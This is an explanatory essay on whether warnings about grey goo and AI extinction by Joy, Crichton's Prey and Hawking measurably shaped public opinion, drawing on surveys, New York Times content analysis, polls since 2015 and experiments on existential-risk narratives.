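Officials and scientists who feared a public panic over these warnings mostly cited newspapers and novels, which don't show how many people noticed the warnings or were frightened by them. Surveys from the years after Joy's essay suggest that most people had barely heard of nanotechnology and that few worried about self-replicating machines. Many more people worry about AI, but pollsters started asking about it too late to show whether Hawking's warnings contributed.

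### Who had heard of nanotechnology

In 2003 British newspapers ran headlines such as "Prince launches crusade against 'grey goo' science". The research firm BMRB then interviewed 1,005 British adults face to face for the Royal Society's study and reported in January 2004 that only 29% had heard of nanotechnology. Of those who could say what it was, most expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse.

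The American public was not much better informed. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reviewed 20 studies for a network of science museums and concluded that fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology and at most a fifth could define it. In a 2005 telephone survey of 1,200 Americans, 42% said they were at least somewhat familiar with nanotechnology after the interviewer read them a definition. The figure for stem cell research was 83%. When other researchers questioned 1,500 people aged 6 to 74, some thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

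A few years later, more than 80% of Americans in another survey had still heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, according to the Nanotechnology Project, a body that studied how to manage it. The headlines about grey goo can't have frightened people who never saw or didn't remember them. But such low awareness also makes the surveys hard to interpret, because many respondents were giving an opinion on something an interviewer had just described to them.

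### How many people feared self-replicating machines

Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University ran the first national survey of American views on nanotechnology in 2004, questioning 1,536 adults by telephone. About 40% expected the benefits to outweigh the risks and 22% expected the opposite. The interviewers also named five risks and asked which was the most important to avoid. The answers appear in Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), a press release about the survey:

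| Most important risk to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy through tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating robots | 12% |

Joy's best-known fear about nanotechnology therefore came last. But the 12% is the share of respondents who chose self-replicating robots over four other risks, not the share of Americans who were afraid of them. It leaves out anyone who was terrified of the robots but slightly more worried about an arms race, and it may include people who considered all five risks remote, since they still had to pick one.

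Another telephone survey that year, of 706 adults, avoided this problem by asking about each risk separately. According to Flagg, 16% agreed that nanotechnology "may lead to the uncontrollable spread of very tiny self-replicating robots", and 60% agreed that it might lead to a loss of privacy. People can agree that something may happen without fearing it, so this question could overstate how many were worried.

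The Foresight Institute's president, Christine Peterson, took Cobb and Macoubrie's survey as a sign that the public had heard the institute's message about nanotechnology's benefits and dangers. This seems unlikely, since about 80% of respondents said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and respondents chose from a list of risks the researchers had written.

In 2001 the sociologist William Bainbridge used a sentence from Joy's essay in an internet survey of 3,909 volunteers, asking whether robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Fewer than one in ten agreed, and almost six in ten agreed that humans would benefit from nanotechnology. The volunteers probably liked science more than most people, so we can't infer what share of the whole country agreed with Joy. Bainbridge also had no answers from before the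 essay to compare with these, so we can't tell whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

### The readers of *Prey*

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* came out in November 2002 and became a bestseller. The following April, the House Committee on Science wrote in a briefing paper that the book had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public.

Cobb and Macoubrie checked whether the novel had affected people's views. Of their 1,536 respondents, 8% (about 120 people) had read it or talked about it, and their views on the balance of risks and benefits did not differ significantly from everyone else's. With a group that small, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about nine percentage points. People who choose to read a thriller about technology may also have different views from the start, which could hide an effect or create a false one. The result makes a dramatic effect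 on readers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of science, studied the question using Amazon's records of which books people bought together in 2004. Readers of popular science books on nanotechnology didn't tend to buy fiction about it, or vice versa, and he found no direct link between the novel *Prey* and any non-fiction book. So *Prey* doesn't seem to have led many people to buy non-fiction to check whether any of it was true, though purchases can't show what its readers believed afterwards.

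### Afraid of a frightened public

Many officials expected much more fear than the surveys found. In a speech to a government meeting in September 2003, Julia Moore, a senior adviser at the National Science Foundation, said a journalist had asked her whether people were really worried or the stories were scaremongering. She told the meeting that the limited polling showed "no popular revolt or groundswell of concern" in America or Europe (Moore 2003, *New Technologies*). About a third of Americans and more than half of Europeans said they didn't know what to think.

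Moore didn't find this reassuring. Twentieth Century Fox had paid $5 million for the film rights to *Prey*, and she feared that a film would give tens or hundreds of millions of people their first impression of nanotechnology. She was writing a book on genetically modified food and thought nanotechnology could meet the same resistance. To make her audience take that possibility seriously, she imagined running a pressure group called the Coalition for Nano-Free Kids. Its poster would show a mother putting sunscreen on her toddler, with the question of whether she was exposing the child to something worse than skin cancer.

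The campaign Moore invented was about nanoparticles in sunscreens already on sale, not swarms of robots. Her example of modified food also shows that worried people don't necessarily reject a product. In a 2001 poll, 52% of Americans thought such food was unsafe, much like the figures in Europe, but Americans kept buying it. She attributed this to their trust in the Food and Drug Administration, whereas the British had stopped trusting their food regulators after mad cow disease. If she was right, the public's reaction to nanotechnology would depend more on how officials behaved than on what Crichton wrote.

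Others thought that the officials were the nervous ones. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, the Dutch scholar Arie Rip studied what people working in nanotechnology believed about the public, including the lesson they drew from genetically modified crops. He said they had "nanophobia-phobia", an exaggerated fear that the public would be afraid. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post about his work, his most telling example was the widespread worry among insiders that a film of *Prey* would cause a major backlash. The film was never made, so their prediction was not tested.

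Carol Lynn Alpert of Boston's Museum of Science was equally unworried, and in *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering* she called the "Drexler-Joy-Crichton apocalyptic scenarios" a sideshow. She cited interviews with 41 groups of visitors at a Chicago museum, very few of whom mentioned fears from science fiction, and some of those were joking. Science museum visitors are not typical of the public, but the national surveys had similar results. Alpert thought earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food had really been about who owned and controlled the technology, and whether government would put the public's interests first.

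In 2007 researchers put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology scientists, and the scientists were more worried about some of the risks. All this suggests that officials gave a popular panic over grey goo more attention than the evidence justified. Moore still had a point about timing, because when most people have no opinion, one accident or successful campaign can change public opinion quickly, and by then it is too late to start earning people's trust. Her fears also led her to recommend better polling and research on harmful effects, which were worth doing anyway.

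### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Newspapers wrote about AI far more than pollsters asked about it. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected every article the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

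They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, 15 cents to read and label each paragraph. Three people rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, on five-point scales. They ticked any specific hopes or concerns it mentioned, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint, and as expressing a concern if at least one reader ticked that concern for any paragraph.

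Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years. People who mostly remember stories about killer robots probably remember them because they were striking. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years.

The increase is uncertain. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs, so a handful of articles could change a year's figure. Counting a concern when only one reader marked it also lets in mistakes. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of those it picked out didn't express the concern. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases.

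An article can also mention losing control without endorsing the worry, as one arguing that Hawking was wrong would. One of the paper's own examples, from 2009, reports that computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. This was Horvitz's own Asilomar panel, which mostly doubted that such a loss would happen.

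The paper's title refers to public perception, but a newspaper's contents are only indirect evidence of what its readers think. To check whether the trend extended beyond the newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on comments about AI posted to Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Mentions of losing control showed a similar trend there. This makes it less likely that the trend came from the newspaper's editors alone, though Reddit's users were not representative of the public and may well have been discussing the same news stories.

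### Hawking in the headlines

Editors often kept the "could" or "may" in Hawking's warnings about AI but left out the circumstances he was describing. The BBC reported in a December 2014 headline that artificial intelligence "could end mankind", but Hawking had specified "full" artificial intelligence. In 2017 the *Independent* kept the "may" in his remark that AI "may replace humans altogether".

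Other headlines were further from what he had said. In 2001 Hawking called himself an optimist in remarks about the next thousand years, but the *Mail & Guardian*'s headline was "Humans are done for, says Hawking". His joint article of May 2014 called for more research and discussed the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, but a later *Huffington Post* headline described him as "terrified" of AI. These examples are conspicuous ones, so they can't show how often editors did this.

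Films supplied much of the imagery. The 2014 article was tied to the release of *Transcendence*, and a later headline about Hawking's warnings used the phrase "rise of the machines", the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film. The teacher who questioned him on Reddit said that classes on AI always ended in what he called "The Terminator Conversation". Fast and Horvitz also illustrated their category for loss of control with Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and with the film *Ex Machina*. Such images make the danger easy to picture, but they misrepresent Hawking's argument, which was about machines that harm people without hating them. A 2015 passage in the *New York Times* reported that Hawking and Musk worried because machines "don't have morality", which is closer to Hawking's point about goals but not quite the same.

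### Polls on AI since 2015

Monmouth University ran one of the first national polls on the subject in April 2015, four months after the BBC interview. It asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. At about the same time, the British Science Association announced that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. The British figure may be lower partly because respondents had to say that AI was a threat, rather than that they were worried it could become one.

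Few polls since then can be compared directly:

| Poll of Americans | What respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, April 2015 | Worry that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% |
| Monmouth, early 2023 | The same | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, mid-2025 | The same | 43% |

The rise between Monmouth's two polls is too large to be a sampling accident, and the second poll came about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Monmouth's 2015 figure is similar to YouGov's 2025 figure, but the two are not directly comparable. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, which is a stronger claim than AI threatening it. YouGov also polls people online, while Monmouth telephoned them, and people answer sensitive or unfamiliar questions differently when they are talking to an interviewer.

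The Pew Research Center has measured a more general unease. Gottfried, Anderson and Pasquini (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reported that 51% of American adults interviewed in August 2024 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the AI experts they surveyed. The public's figure was 37% in 2021 and 50% in June 2025. The question's fairly consistent wording is an advantage, but the answers don't distinguish people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction.

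None of these series starts before Hawking's interview. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the European Union's Eurobarometer, a survey of more than 26,000 people each time. The share with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in late 2014 and 61% in 2017. Most of that fall came before Hawking could have had much influence on it. By 2017 the question also covered artificial intelligence, so the later drop may come from the new wording.

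### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a Swiss programme for research on digitalisation.

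The two political scientists randomly assigned people to read different headlines. Some described AI as a catastrophic danger, others described harms it was already causing, and others described its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various risks. Those who had read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

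*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the result but objected to Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The essay argued that any bias of hers would have favored the opposite finding, which makes her result easier to believe.

The experiments are good evidence against the psychological version of the complaint. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference between the groups must come from the headlines and not from the kind of people who read them. But people can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. The experiments couldn't test whether extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers and committees, or what happens after years of such headlines.

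Raising people's concern in a survey is also much easier than getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure for rules on AI. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in such a scenario. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. As campaigners looking for messages that work, they had a reason to want an accurate answer, but the test measured immediate reactions and can't show who would later write to a politician.

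### No measured effect on opinion

No survey or experiment links a warning by Joy, Rees or Hawking to a measured change in public opinion. For Joy, the best evidence is the small number of people who agreed with his sentence in 2001. The letters in *Wired* can't show what the public believed because the magazine selected them. Nobody seems to have polled the public about Rees's odds, and his influence on a 2003 survey would have been hard to separate from that of the anthrax letters and SARS.

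The evidence for Hawking is better, but it concerns what people talked about. Two researchers in São Paulo analysed Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 and found that its risks became a common subject only after the last quarter of 2014. Most posts about risk concerned existential danger. No AI disaster had happened that could explain the change, and the researchers credited public statements by well-known experts. Hawking's BBC interview fell in that quarter, but so did Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out that summer. The posts also don't show that people believed the warnings, since people sometimes repost a famous person's warning to mock it.

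Hawking probably had some effect on public opinion, since a few headlines changed people's answers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, although those participants answered immediately after reading. In 2004 Cobb gave some of his respondents extra information about the risks or benefits of nanotechnology, and it changed their attitudes by 10% at most, even though they had only just heard it. To detect the effect of one interview, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after 2 December 2014 and record who had heard about the interview.
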